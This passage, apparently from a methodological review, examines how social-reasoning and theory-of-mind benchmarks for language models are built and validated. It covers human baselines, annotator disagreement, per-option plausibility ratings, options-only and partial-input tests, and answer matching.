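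Sap and colleagues used new workers for the baseline, which avoids the circularity described above. Huang and colleagues had too few people for that, so they had each person answer only items whose labels that person had not inspected. Hu and colleagues recruited five testers but don't say whether these included any of the four students who had rated the items.

Before the real test, Hu's testers all answered the same 30 practice questions, and no two differed on more than three. Each then answered a separate set of 50 items, and together they got 222 of 250 right. The standard error of this score is 2.0 points if the 250 answers are independent. But Huang's annotators differed by 16 points on identical items, and if Hu's testers vary as much, the standard error is closer to 3 points. Because each item was answered only once, we also can't tell a weak tester from a hard set of questions.

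A human baseline also depends on whether it uses individual answers or a majority vote. On Huang's 50 shared items, the average annotator scored 87.6% and the majority vote scored 98%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the eight models in that study, scored 73% on the full benchmark, 16 points behind single human answers and about 25 points behind the vote. Single answers are the fairer comparison because the model also answered once, but the vote better indicates how many items are answerable. Huang and colleagues use single answers and warn that this baseline is not a human ceiling.

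People and models often get different inputs. Huang's annotators watched the clips with sound, while three of the eight models, including GPT-4o, got 32 still frames and no audio. In the main AffToM comparison, models got 64 frames and no subtitles. Adding subtitles raised GPT-5.5's score from 63.6% to 68.2%, so missing dialogue probably explains part of its 25-point gap to the human baseline.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in AI models. It asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any important differences between their test and the model's. Social-reasoning papers could adopt the same list unchanged.

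### A baseline at chance

Lay participants scored so low on DialToM that the results need an explanation. Three participants answered each of 900 items about a speaker's beliefs, feelings and other mental states. They scored 32.3% on the counseling conversations and about 24% on the other two types. Guessing would have given 25%, and GPT-5 scored between 93% and 95% on the same task. Yadav and colleagues examined the 2,700 individual answers to look for the cause.

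They first checked whether people had favored a position on the screen. With no preference, each of the four positions would get about 675 answers, but the counts were 727, 679, 614 and 680. A chi-square test, which adds up the squared differences from 675 and divides the total by 675, gives 9.58 (p = 0.02). The preference may be real, but it is too small to explain scores this low, since the most popular position got 27% of the answers instead of 25%.

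Next they checked whether the wrong answers were spread across the three distractors or clustered on one. They took the 657 items on which at least two of the three participants were wrong, which had 1,897 wrong answers between them. These totals imply that all three participants were wrong on 583 items, nearly two thirds of the 900. For each item the researchers computed the normalized entropy of the wrong answers:

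H = −Σ q_j log q_j / log 3

where q_j is the share of wrong answers that went to distractor j. H is 0 if everyone who was wrong chose the same distractor and 1 if the wrong answers were evenly spread. People picking distractors at random would average about 0.59 on these items. The observed average was 0.083, so people who got an item wrong nearly always chose the same wrong option.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the distractors work as intended and that the task is hard but well specified. That is possible, but it fits poorly with other parts of the paper. Workers had to score at least 80% on a version of this task to qualify, and the verifiers agreed almost unanimously on which options were correct. It would be odd for a similar group to agree almost as strongly on the wrong ones.

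A misaligned answer key would produce the same pattern. If the options were shuffled for participants but graded in a different order, people could understand the conversations, agree with each other, and still match the key only about a quarter of the time. The paper has no direct evidence that this happened, but its error analysis doesn't rule it out. Comparing the text of the options participants chose with the text of the gold labels would test this. Until that is done, the lay score is weak evidence that people find the task hard, and even weaker evidence that models are better at it than people.

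The experts did DialToM's other task, so their scores don't settle the matter. In this task, participants see a profile of a speaker's mental state, but not the conversation, and choose which of four continuations fits. A professional counselor got all 20 items right, and a co-author with experience in assessing such dialogues got 16, as did Gemini 3 Pro. Most other models scored below 25% on the full set for this task. With only 20 items, the 95% interval for the co-author runs from roughly 56% to 94%, and no lay participants attempted this task.

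### Disputed items as data

The experts' items had also passed a strict filter. For the counseling part of this task, Yadav and colleagues gave their verifiers 400 items and kept only 136. They regard this loss as a sign of quality because the filter removes items that people can't settle. Sap and colleagues' majority rule also removes such items, but it is less strict.

Filtering out items that people disagree on raises the human baseline almost automatically. Suppose people score 95% on four fifths of the items and 40% on the remaining fifth, where they disagree. Their overall score is 84%. If the builder drops the disputed items, it rises to 95%, though people's ability hasn't changed. The filtered benchmark measures performance on situations that most people interpret alike. That may be what the builder wants, but people interpret many real social situations differently, and a model that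 handles the clear cases well could still be overconfident in the others.

Whether to keep a disputed item depends on why people disagree. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which proposes a statistical model of human labeling, separates two causes. People may hold different but equally defensible views of the correct label, or they may hold the same view and express it unreliably. A single gold label makes sense if the second is the only cause. Somebody who answers "box" in the story of Sally and the marble has made a mistake, but somebody who answers "proud" in the item about Ash probably hasn't.

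Asking the same people again a few weeks later can help separate slips from real differences in interpretation, because slips should mostly disappear and real differences should persist. Some evidence already suggests that disagreement is partly systematic, not just the result of carelessness. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) tracked individual annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they consistently differed in which labels they favored and in the kinds of reasoning they gave.

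A builder who wants to preserve disagreement among readers can publish the share of votes for each option. Suppose 60% of readers think that Ash will feel relieved, 30% proud and 10% accomplished. Ordinary scoring gives a model full credit for "relieved" and none for "proud". The builder can instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options with the readers' shares, by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. A model that gives "relieved" a probability of 100% scores 0.4, one that gives "accomplished" 100% scores 0.9, and one that matches the readers' shares exactly scores 0, which is the best possible score.

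The main objection is the cost of collecting enough votes per item. With five votes, the standard error on a share of 60% is 22 percentage points, so a 3–2 split is weak evidence of how readers in general would divide. With 100 votes it is about 5 points. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of whether models' reasoning can explain human disagreement, uses one dataset with 100 annotators per item, but its social questions are 125 Social IQA items for which five people had rated every option separately. Collecting 100 votes for each of Social IQA's 1,954 development items would take almost 200,000 answers.

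A cheaper compromise is to put the disputed items in a separate set, collect many votes only for those, and report accuracy on the undisputed items as usual. The builder would still have to decide which disagreements are mistakes, but other researchers could check those decisions against the votes.

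## Rating the plausibility of each option separately

When readers split 3–2 over a complete item, two options may be about equally good, or some readers may have been careless, and the vote doesn't show which. Asking people how likely each option is by itself can help, because an item with two very likely answers probably has no single correct one, whichever gets more votes.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, tried this on 250 items. Half came from the development set of Social IQA and half from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of general everyday knowledge with five options per item.

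### How the ratings work

The researchers split each item into pairs of the question and one option, and included the story for Social IQA. Workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, rated each pair as 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) or 5 (very likely). Five people rated each pair, for a total of 5,000 ratings. Nobody rated two options of the same item, so nobody could compare them. For each item, the researchers averaged the ratings of each option and checked whether the option with the highest average was the gold label.

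A separate group saw the complete items and picked the best option. Each item got five votes, and five more if no option led by at least two votes. Of the 250 items, 56 needed the extra votes.

These are the ratings for how Ash will feel after retaking and passing a failed test:

| Option | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished (gold label) | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
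| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

Palta and colleagues point out on their poster about the study that the gold label ranked last in plausibility. This was because two of the five raters gave it a 2, while the other three gave it an average of 4.7. Perhaps those two thought that passing on the second attempt isn't much of an accomplishment.

### What the ratings found

The top-rated option differed from the gold label in 22.4% of the items, or 28 of 125 in each benchmark. Raters agreed less about Social IQA (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46) than about CommonsenseQA (0.64). Palta and colleagues suspect that this is because social situations are harder to judge. Part of the difference may also arise because alpha tends to be higher when the options differ more in plausibility, and the least plausible option averaged 2.12 in Social IQA but 1.43 in CommonsenseQA.

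Items with a small gap between the two top-rated options tended to get more divided votes. The correlation between the gap and the leading option's share of the votes was about 0.40, so the gap accounts for about 16% of the variation in that share. A small gap is useful for flagging items that may divide voters, but the relationship is too weak for the gap to be a good substitute for the vote.

The researchers then read all the mismatched items and an equal number of the others. Most of the mismatched items had a visible problem. Often the reader had to assume something that the item didn't state, as with Ash, or an option didn't fit the question, which is a known risk of question-switched answers. A few questions made no sense or had no good answer. Most of the items without a mismatch had no prominent problem.

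Palta and colleagues suggest adding an option such as "question does not make sense", especially if software assigns the questions. This would help only if the option were sometimes correct, because a model could otherwise learn to ignore it.

They also tested nine language models on the complete items. The Social IQA results were:

| Who answered | Mismatched items | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 53.8% | 84.1% |
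| GPT-4 alone | 53.8% | 89.9% |
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% |

The percentages are consistent with 26 mismatched items and 89 others, presumably because ten of the 125 items served as worked examples in the prompts. With 26 items, the standard error of a single model's score is about 10 points. Scores on the mismatched items dropped by 30 points for models and 23 for people, but the 7-point difference is too small to show that models have more trouble with these items. The human scores are also based on majority votes rather than individual answers.

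The models, which include LLaMA-2 and an early 2024 version of GPT-4, are now very old. A 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers used newer models but had them rate options individually, so it doesn't update these accuracies. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily do better on the mismatched items, because a model that judged plausibility exactly as the raters did would pick the top-rated option each time and get all of those items wrong.

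On the 26 items where the plausibility ratings disagreed with the gold label, people who saw all the options together chose the gold label 71% of the time. If we trust their vote, most of the mismatches were false alarms. They voted against the gold label on roughly 7 or 8 of these items and on 5 of the 89 others. Comparing ratings with gold labels therefore caught about 60% of the labels that a new vote would overturn, with two or three false alarms for each one caught.

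### How much mismatch five ratings produce by themselves

Some false alarms are inevitable with only five ratings per option. If individual ratings of an option have a standard deviation of σ, and n different people rate each option, the standard error of the gap between two options is

σ√(2/n)

If alpha was calculated by treating the ratings as numbers, then alpha and the spread of the average ratings in Social IQA imply a σ of about 1 point. With five ratings per option, the standard error of the gap between two options' average ratings is then 0.63 points. The table shows how often the less plausible of two options would get the higher average.

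| True gap | 5 ratings per option | 20 ratings per option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 35% | 21% |
| 0.5 points | 21% | 6% |
| 1 point | 6% | under 0.1% |

To estimate the overall effect, suppose that every gold label really is the most plausible option. Suppose also that the true gaps between it and its closest rival follow half of a bell curve, so that small gaps are the most common. The observed gaps in Social IQA average 1.10 points with a standard deviation of 0.77. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.18 reproduces both figures closely once we add the noise. The expected rate of mismatches is then

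arctan(0.63/1.18)/π ≈ 0.16

So even if every label were correct, noise could produce mismatches in about 16% of the items, or 20 of the 125. This estimate is rough and ignores the third option, but it isn't very sensitive to σ. In *SHOE* (2026), where people rated the similarity of two descriptions of an action from 0 to 4, σ was 0.76, which would give 12%. The three options in Ash's item have a σ of about 1.2, which would give 19%.

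The 22.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how many gold labels are wrong. This doesn't contradict the manual inspection, because the items that noise flips most easily have two nearly equal options, and those items also look ambiguous to a careful reader. But five new raters would probably produce a somewhat different list of items.

SHOE concluded that five raters were enough. That may well be right for its purpose, which was to check whether an automatic score tracks human judgment across 500 pairs. Noise in any one average rating matters much less there than in a comparison between two options of the same item.

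A common way to choose the number of raters has the same limitation. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing benchmark, uses the Spearman–Brown formula:

ρ_k = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Here ρ₁ is the expected correlation between two people's ratings, and ρ_k is the reliability of an average of k ratings. If we use Social IQA's alpha of 0.46 as ρ₁, five ratings give a reliability of 0.81, and eleven give 0.90. These figures describe how well the averages separate all the options in the benchmark, including the clearly implausible ones. Even with eleven ratings, two options half a point apart would come out in the wrong order 12% of the time.

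Context can also make ratings noisier. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of meaning, estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes about 14 raters per item without context and 25 to 29 with it.

Preventing people from comparing options adds noise, because some people rate everything low. If the same person rated both "relieved" and "proud", this habit would lower both scores and leave the gap between them unchanged, but when different people rate them, it can distort the gap. A builder can reduce the problem by having each person rate options from many different items and subtracting that person's average from each rating. Giving separate batches to separate groups makes the problem worse. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), simulating such batches raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic language.

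### Whether the most plausible option is the correct one

Palta and colleagues argue that the correct option should be the one people agree is most plausible, and that an option's plausibility shouldn't depend on the other options. An option like "none of the above" is an exception. This standard is reasonable for questions about what will probably happen next, but it fails in some other cases.

Rating options separately can favor vague statements over specific ones. "Alex will want to do something about the mess" must be at least as likely as "Alex will want to mop up", since mopping is one way of doing something about it. A rater who takes the scale literally should therefore never score the vague option lower, but someone choosing between the two might prefer the specific one because it says more. Benchmark builders can avoid this conflict by keeping the options equally specific, or by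 dropping distractors that the correct option entails, as Social IQA does.

A more serious problem for theory-of-mind tests is that an answer can be right even if most people get it wrong. In a hard false-belief story, raters who lose track of who saw what will rate the wrong location as very likely. The story determines the correct answer, so the ratings would measure the item's difficulty rather than whether its label is right.

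Plausibility also depends on who is rating. Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, collected ratings from volunteers in Ghana and the United States. For a question about where to save coins, the top-rated answer was a susu box in Ghana and a piggy bank in the US, both with a perfect 5.0. Palta and colleagues used only raters based in the US, so a mismatch in their study shows that the gold label may be wrong for Americans but provides little evidence about anyone else.

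Only the order of the options matters when picking the most plausible one, so *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (2025), which estimates plausibility with language models, treats relative order as more important than exact values. Benchmark builders also need the values, because an item whose options average 4.8 and 4.7 is much worse than one whose options average 4.8 and 2.1, even though the order is the same.

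### Arguments that move the ratings

The follow-up, *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), tested how easily ratings change. It used 100 of the same questions, keeping the gold label and one random distractor for each. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for and a short argument against each option. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold label is "bedroom". The argument for it is that bedrooms are private, and the argument against it is that people in many households share them. New raters saw each option with one or both arguments, which added 3,000 ratings.

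The average ratings for Social IQA were:

| What raters saw | Gold label | Distractor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 |
| Argument for the option | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| Argument against it | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 |

Every kind of argument shrank the gap by at least 40%. Ratings for the gold labels fell even when the argument supported them. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder why it needs an argument. They didn't test this, and raters may instead have moved toward the middle of the scale because they had more to think about.

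The ratings without arguments came from the 2024 study, so some of the change could be due to different raters. Comparing the second and third rows avoids this problem. Replacing an argument for an option with one against it lowered ratings by 1.12 points for gold labels and 0.96 for distractors. These drops are about as large as the average gap between the two top-rated options in the original study.

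The paper also reports an anchoring effect, in which an option's original rating limits how much an argument can raise it. This may be partly an artifact, because an option that got a high average by luck will tend to fall when new people rate it, with or without an argument. With the noise estimated above, this alone would lower gold labels' ratings by about 0.4 points for each extra point in their original rating, and the study found 0.46.

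Replacing human raters with language models wouldn't solve the problem. The 17 models in the study also rated options higher after an argument in favor and lower after one against, and opposing arguments affected OpenAI's models more than they affected people. Builders who use a model to write items often also ask it to explain the answer. The people who rate the options shouldn't see that explanation or the gold label.

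### Choosing a minimum gap and a minimum rating

If each option gets five ratings with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gold label should lead the next option by at least 1 point. That lead is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, so it would rarely occur by chance if the two options were tied. Lowering the minimum lead to half a point while keeping the same standard requires 20 ratings per option.

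A strict 1-point rule would reject roughly half of the Social IQA sample, including many good items. The rule would work better as a way to decide which items need more ratings. A builder could accept an item if the gold label leads by a point, rewrite it if another option leads by a point, and collect another 15 or so ratings per option for the rest. If the gap is then still under half a point, the item probably needs a new distractor.

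Absurd distractors can easily produce a large gap, so the distractors need a minimum rating too. Acquaye and colleagues took the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers from each country, which gave every item two good options and two bad ones. For the question about coins, one bad option was a wishing well. When Llama3-70B saw only the four options, it picked a good one 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the question raised this to 92%. The distractors hardly matter for their goal of comparing the two countries' answers, but in an ordinary benchmark, distractors like these would do very little to test social reasoning.

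On the scale that Palta and colleagues used, 2 is a natural minimum for a distractor's average rating, because a lower average means that at least one rater called the option impossible. If the lowest ratings in the Social IQA sample follow a bell curve, about 43% of the items have a distractor rated below 2.

But a low rating isn't always a flaw. In the story of Sally and the marble, a careful reader should rate "box" as close to impossible, because Sally doesn't know the marble is there. "Lose her credit card" would also get a very low rating for what Remy wants to do at the hotel. But unlike "lose her credit card", "box" sounds reasonable to someone who hasn't read the story.

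Builders could separate the two cases by having another group rate each option with the question but without the story. A good distractor should average at least 3 ("plausible") in this group and score at least a point lower than the gold label among people who have read the story. One that scores below 2 in both groups needs replacing. These cutoffs come from the wording of the scale and the arithmetic above, so builders should try them on a small batch first.

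Ratings can't replace a vote on the finished items. Acquaye and colleagues had already chosen their options by rating, but they still dropped 50 of 225 questions because the top-rated option didn't reach their strict threshold of 75% agreement among people who saw the complete item.

Palta and colleagues call their method expensive and hard to apply to an entire dataset. Their study cost $1,052 for 6,530 ratings and votes, or about 16 cents each. At that price, collecting five ratings for every option in Social IQA's development set would cost about $4,700, and collecting 20 would cost about $19,000. For a new benchmark with 500 four-option items, five ratings per option would cost about $1,600, or $3,200 if a second group rated the options without the story.

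## Testing whether the options alone reveal the answer

Raters who don't see the story can help identify distractors that only the story rules out, but paying people to rate every option is expensive. Running a language model on a whole benchmark with parts of each item removed costs much less. If the model still scores well above chance, the remaining parts reveal some of the answers.

### Training a model on partial items or prompting one

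A partial-input test can withhold the story, the question or both, and an options-only test withholds both. With video, a tester can also remove only the sound, and Huang and colleagues supply a muted copy of each of their 532 game clips for this purpose.

Researchers run these tests in two ways. One is to train a model on thousands of incomplete items with their gold labels, then test it on new items from the same benchmark. This model can learn any regularity in the benchmark, including ones nobody thought to look for. The other is to prompt an existing model to choose an answer to an incomplete item without training it on the benchmark first. This model has to rely mostly on what it already knows.

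Training a model on the options alone can reveal much more than prompting it with them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tried both with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training, compared with 10% for chance.

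Prompting a model with only the options and training a classifier on them can lead to opposite conclusions about a benchmark. Other researchers had found that models could often complete the sentences in HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, without seeing how they began. They published a cleaned subset, GoldenSwag, on which options-only prompting worked less well. But the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on options alone scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag.

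Neither method can prove that a benchmark is clean, because a better model might find cues that this one missed. Suppose a guesser sees a single option that is equally likely to be a correct option or a distractor. The best possible accuracy is

(1 + TV)/2

where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of option. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. The classifier that judged single story endings with 64.5% accuracy therefore shows that TV was at least 0.29 for those endings. The true value could be much higher.

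A prompted model can also beat chance if it favors a position that happens to hold the correct option more often. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) ran options-only tests on four-option items from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A on 92% of the items, and that habit alone would have produced a score of 28.7%. To remove this effect, Ovcharov put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its four accuracies add up to 100% and average exactly 25%, so any excess must come from the content.

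Ovcharov applied this correction to 18 models on 8,128 items that a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had mostly failed to guess. Fourteen of the models stayed within about 3 points of chance, but GPT-5.6 was 26.5 points above it. A builder who runs an options-only test with one cheap model could easily miss a problem this large.

### How much Social IQA's options give away

Sap and colleagues ran partial-input tests on Social IQA in 2019 with BERT-large, a language model with 340 million parameters that they had trained on the benchmark. These are its scores on the development set:

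| What the model saw | Accuracy | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Story, question and options | 66.0% | 32.7 |
| Question and options | 52.7% | 19.4 |
| Story and options | 52.1% | 18.8 |
| Options only | 45.5% | 12.2 |

The options alone account for 12.2 of the 32.7 points above chance, or 37%. The options and question together, without the story, account for 59%.

Sap and colleagues concluded that the model needs both the story and the question. It does need both to reach its best score, since removing either one lowers the score by 13 or 14 points. But little of the score depends on combining the two. In the table, adding only the question to the options raises the score by 7.2 points, and adding only the story raises it by 6.6. If these gains simply added up, the model would score 59.3% on the full item. It scores 6.7 points higher than that, which is a rough measure of what it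 gains from reading the question in light of the story, the ability the benchmark is supposed to test.

The same options-only score can come from different numbers of flawed items. A score of 45.5% could mean that the options give away the answer in about 18% of items and the model guesses on the rest, or that the model can rule out just one distractor in about 73% of items. A builder would repair these two benchmarks differently, so it helps to look at individual items as well as the overall score.

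The figure probably also understates the problem, because BERT-large is very weak by current standards and Sap and colleagues had already used a classifier to remove the easier items from the development set.

### Social-IQ, solved without the videos

Social-IQ, a separate benchmark despite the similar name, has 6,090 questions about people in 1,015 short videos. Each question comes with four correct and three incorrect answers, from which researchers build items with two or four options. In *DeSIQ*, Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) trained T5-small, a small language model, on the options alone. It scored 100% on both the two-option and four-option versions. On Social-IQ 2.0, which has mostly new questions and answers, it scored 63.35% with four options.

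They then changed the options in the development set in four ways to find out what the model had learned. Each change replaced either the distractors or the correct option with options from a different question. If the correct option was replaced, its replacement counted as correct. The model still saw only the options.

| Change to the options | Social-IQ, two options | Social-IQ, four options | Social-IQ 2.0, four options |
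|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 63.35% |
| Other distractors replace the distractors | 97.37% | 99.97% | 59.66% |
| Other correct options replace the distractors | 50.21% | 25.03% | 24.72% |
| Another distractor replaces the correct option | 49.93% | 23.76% | 23.72% |
| Another correct option replaces the correct option | 97.25% | 100% | 62.36% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The model does well whenever one option was written as a correct answer and the rest as wrong ones, even if the options come from different questions. Its accuracy falls to chance when all the options were written as correct answers, or all as wrong ones. So the model must be recognizing correct options as a class.

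A model can also beat an options-only test by comparing the options within an item, for example by picking the one on a different topic from the rest. Mixing in options from unrelated questions would disrupt such comparisons, but it barely changed the scores, so the cue must be in each option by itself.

Guo and colleagues don't identify the cue. Writers' habits could plausibly explain 63% on Social-IQ 2.0, but 100% is much harder to explain that way, because people aren't that consistent. A difference in how the dataset files store correct and incorrect answers would produce the same pattern. Either cause is equally bad for anyone using the benchmark, but a storage problem would be easier to fix.

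### Testing the repair

Guo and colleagues used one of these changes to build a repaired benchmark, DeSIQ. They replaced every distractor with a correct answer to another question. One version takes these answers from other videos, and a harder version takes them from the same video, so they are more likely to mention the same people.

With two options, T5-small fell to about 50% when it saw only the options. With four, it scored 34.15% on the version with distractors from other videos. Guo and colleagues call this close to random, but on 762 development questions it is more than five standard errors above the 25% expected by chance. An item's three distractors may all have come from the same other question, which would make them resemble each other and leave the correct option as the odd one out. This is a guess, because the paper describes the sampling in detail only for two options.

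A larger problem appears when the model is also given the question. Guo and colleagues tested T5-small on four-option items without the video or a transcript. They first encoded the question and each option separately, turning each into a list of numbers before combining them, and the model scored 27.57%. When they joined the question and options into a single text, so that the model could compare the words directly, it scored 62.43%.

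The remaining cue is relevance. A question-switched answer can be the wrong kind of answer, like "have slippery hands" in the item about Alex. For example, "No, he is being sarcastic" can't explain why a man seems sad. Taking the distractors from the same video didn't remove the cue, since T5-small scored 62.47% on that version.

On the version with distractors from other videos, the model scored 62.43% without the video and 72.69% with it, so it could get 37 of its 48 points above chance without the video. Guo and colleagues prompted ChatGPT without training it, and it did about as well on the repaired Social-IQ 2.0, scoring 59.61% with only the question and options and 59.24% when they added the transcript.

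Guo and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and some results suggest that training was unstable. On the repaired Social-IQ 2.0, for example, T5-small scored 57.23% with the question and options but only 37.72% when it also had the transcript, video and audio. Differences of a few points mean little. But the relevance cue appears in both versions of DeSIQ, in the repaired Social-IQ 2.0 and with two very different models.

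Like Possible Stories, DeSIQ shows why an options-only test isn't enough for a social benchmark. A benchmark builder who ran only that test, or used only the first model design, would have concluded that the repair had almost worked.

Another possible repair is to write options with almost no content of their own. Ovcharov found that options-only accuracy was at chance on LEXam, a law benchmark whose options, such as "i and iii", refer to statements in the question. A social benchmark could ask who believes the marble is in the basket and offer "Sally", "Anne", "both" and "neither". A guesser who sees only these options can learn little except how often "both" is correct.

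### Finding the items that don't need the story

Benchmark builders can't tell from an overall score which items to fix. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, propose a measure for single items. They trained a model on the questions and options of reading tests, without the passages. It scored 57% on RACE++, a set of English exams for Chinese students, and 69% on CosmosQA, which tests everyday reasoning. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

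Their measure uses the probabilities p that the model assigns to the options:

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

N is the effective number of options. It equals the actual number if the model gives every option the same probability, and 1 if it gives all the probability to one option. In the item about Remy at the hotel, a model that gives "lose her credit card" 0% and the other two options 50% each has an N of 2. A model that gives one option 90% and the others 5% each has an N of about 1.5. Because models tend to be overconfident, Liusie and colleagues first adjusted the probabilities to match the model's actual accuracy.

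Three graduate students then answered RACE++ questions without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest N and 32% on the 100 with the highest. So people can use the same shortcuts as the model, at least on its most confident answers. A human baseline of 90% on the complete items may therefore also come partly from guessing well, and only testing people without the story would show how much.

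A second measure, the drop in H when the model gets the passage, approximates how much information the passage provides. Reading the passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points on questions where H fell a lot, but by under 25 points where it fell little.

For some questions, H rose. Liusie and colleagues suggest that the passage in these questions contradicts normal expectations, so the model is confidently wrong without reading it. A social benchmark should have many items like this, because a guesser who relies on typical behavior will get them wrong. Rejecting every item with a low N would remove them, so a builder should first check whether the confident guess is correct.

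### Does a good guess count as cheating?

Chandak and colleagues regard options-only success as a flaw of the multiple-choice format. They see choosing from a list as a different task from producing an answer, because it only requires telling the correct option apart from the others. They trained Qwen3-4B on the options alone from several well-known benchmarks, and it scored high on most of them. It reached 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, without the images or the questions.

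Their results also suggest that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the questions in an older exam benchmark, MMLU, from four options to ten. The trained classifier scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, even though chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%. If the classifier either detects a giveaway or guesses at random, the share of items with a giveaway rose from 19% to 34%.

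Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that success with the options alone is not always a flaw. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5, only the options from 1,000 questions in each of three exam benchmarks. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where chance is about 25%. The researchers then read 180 explanations that three models wrote while choosing answers on ARC, half for correct choices and half for wrong ones.

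Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed a question and then chose correctly, its question matched the real one 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. On MMLU the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues argue that inferring a question and then answering it takes skills that the test is meant to measure.

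The explanations might not describe how the models really chose, so Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. Models usually kept the same answer when asked to explain themselves. Another model could predict the answer from the explanation over 90% of the time. When the researchers planted obvious cues in the options, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the problem. These results make the explanations more credible, but a model could pass all three checks and still leave out a cue that influenced it.

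A model might also know the question from its training data. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) asked 14 models to reconstruct medical exam questions from their options, and the strongest models succeeded on about one in four questions. They treat this as a sign of memorization, though they acknowledge that distinctive options could also lead a model to the right question. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out memorization, but none of the reconstructed questions in their study matched the original word for word.

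The two approaches measure partly different things, because a classifier trained on the options learns patterns specific to that benchmark, while a prompted model mostly draws on general knowledge. Both can raise scores on the same benchmark. Qwen3-4B scored 18 points higher on MMLU-Pro with training than with prompting, and it's hard to see that gain as evidence of skill.

### Whether models use the shortcut when they don't need it

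A model that can guess the answer without the question might still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers. As with CogToM's two items about Xiaohong, a model that looks only at the options will get exactly one of each pair right.

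The pairs came from six existing commonsense benchmarks. Two items could form a pair if the correct option of each meant nearly the same as a distractor of the other. This made it likely that both options would be plausible for both questions. An algorithm then found the largest set of pairs in which no item appeared twice, which gave 820 items.

Twelve language models answered both these items and the originals, and their rankings hardly changed. Any model that had ranked highly on the originals by exploiting the options should have dropped in the ranking on the paired items. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 when the prompt included five worked examples and 0.91 when it included ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so only about four pairs switched order with five examples and about three with ten.

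Balepur and Rudinger conclude that options-only shortcuts don't explain the models' high rankings. The result supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about scores. If all 12 models gained ten points from shortcuts, removing the shortcuts would lower every score and leave the ranking unchanged. Also, only 53 of the 820 items came from Social IQA, so a problem specific to social questions could easily have gone unnoticed.

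### Why guessing the question excuses less when there is a story

A science exam tests knowledge the student already has. If a model works out from the options that a question is about renewable energy and then picks the renewable source, it has used the knowledge the exam is meant to test, and seeing the original question would have added little.

A false-belief item is different because the answer depends on what happened in the story. Given only the options "basket" and "box", a model might correctly guess that the question is where Sally will look for her marble, but the options don't show whether she saw Anne move it. If she did, the answer is "box". A model that answers "basket" without the story is guessing that this is the usual version, in which she didn't, and it can be right without keeping track of what anyone saw.

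The item about Alex is in between, because guessing that somebody made a mess takes some social knowledge. But the model would give the same answer if the story said that Alex's roommate had already started mopping, so the guess isn't evidence that it can reason about a particular person.

This also applies when the model is given the question but not the story. The score in that condition is probably the most important partial-input score for a benchmark that claims to test theory of mind, and builders should report it even if the options-only score is at chance.

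### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options. In their method, answer matching, a model sees only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then decides whether this answer means the same thing as the reference answer, which is easier than judging its correctness without a reference.

One test of the method used hard mathematics problems, where a program can check free-form answers by rule. Scott's pi, which is equivalent to Fleiss' kappa with two raters, measured agreement with the program's grades. A small model that matched answers to the reference answer reached 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer but 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached only 0.26, mostly because the tested model picked correct options for problems it couldn't solve without them. On two other exam benchmarks,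 recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

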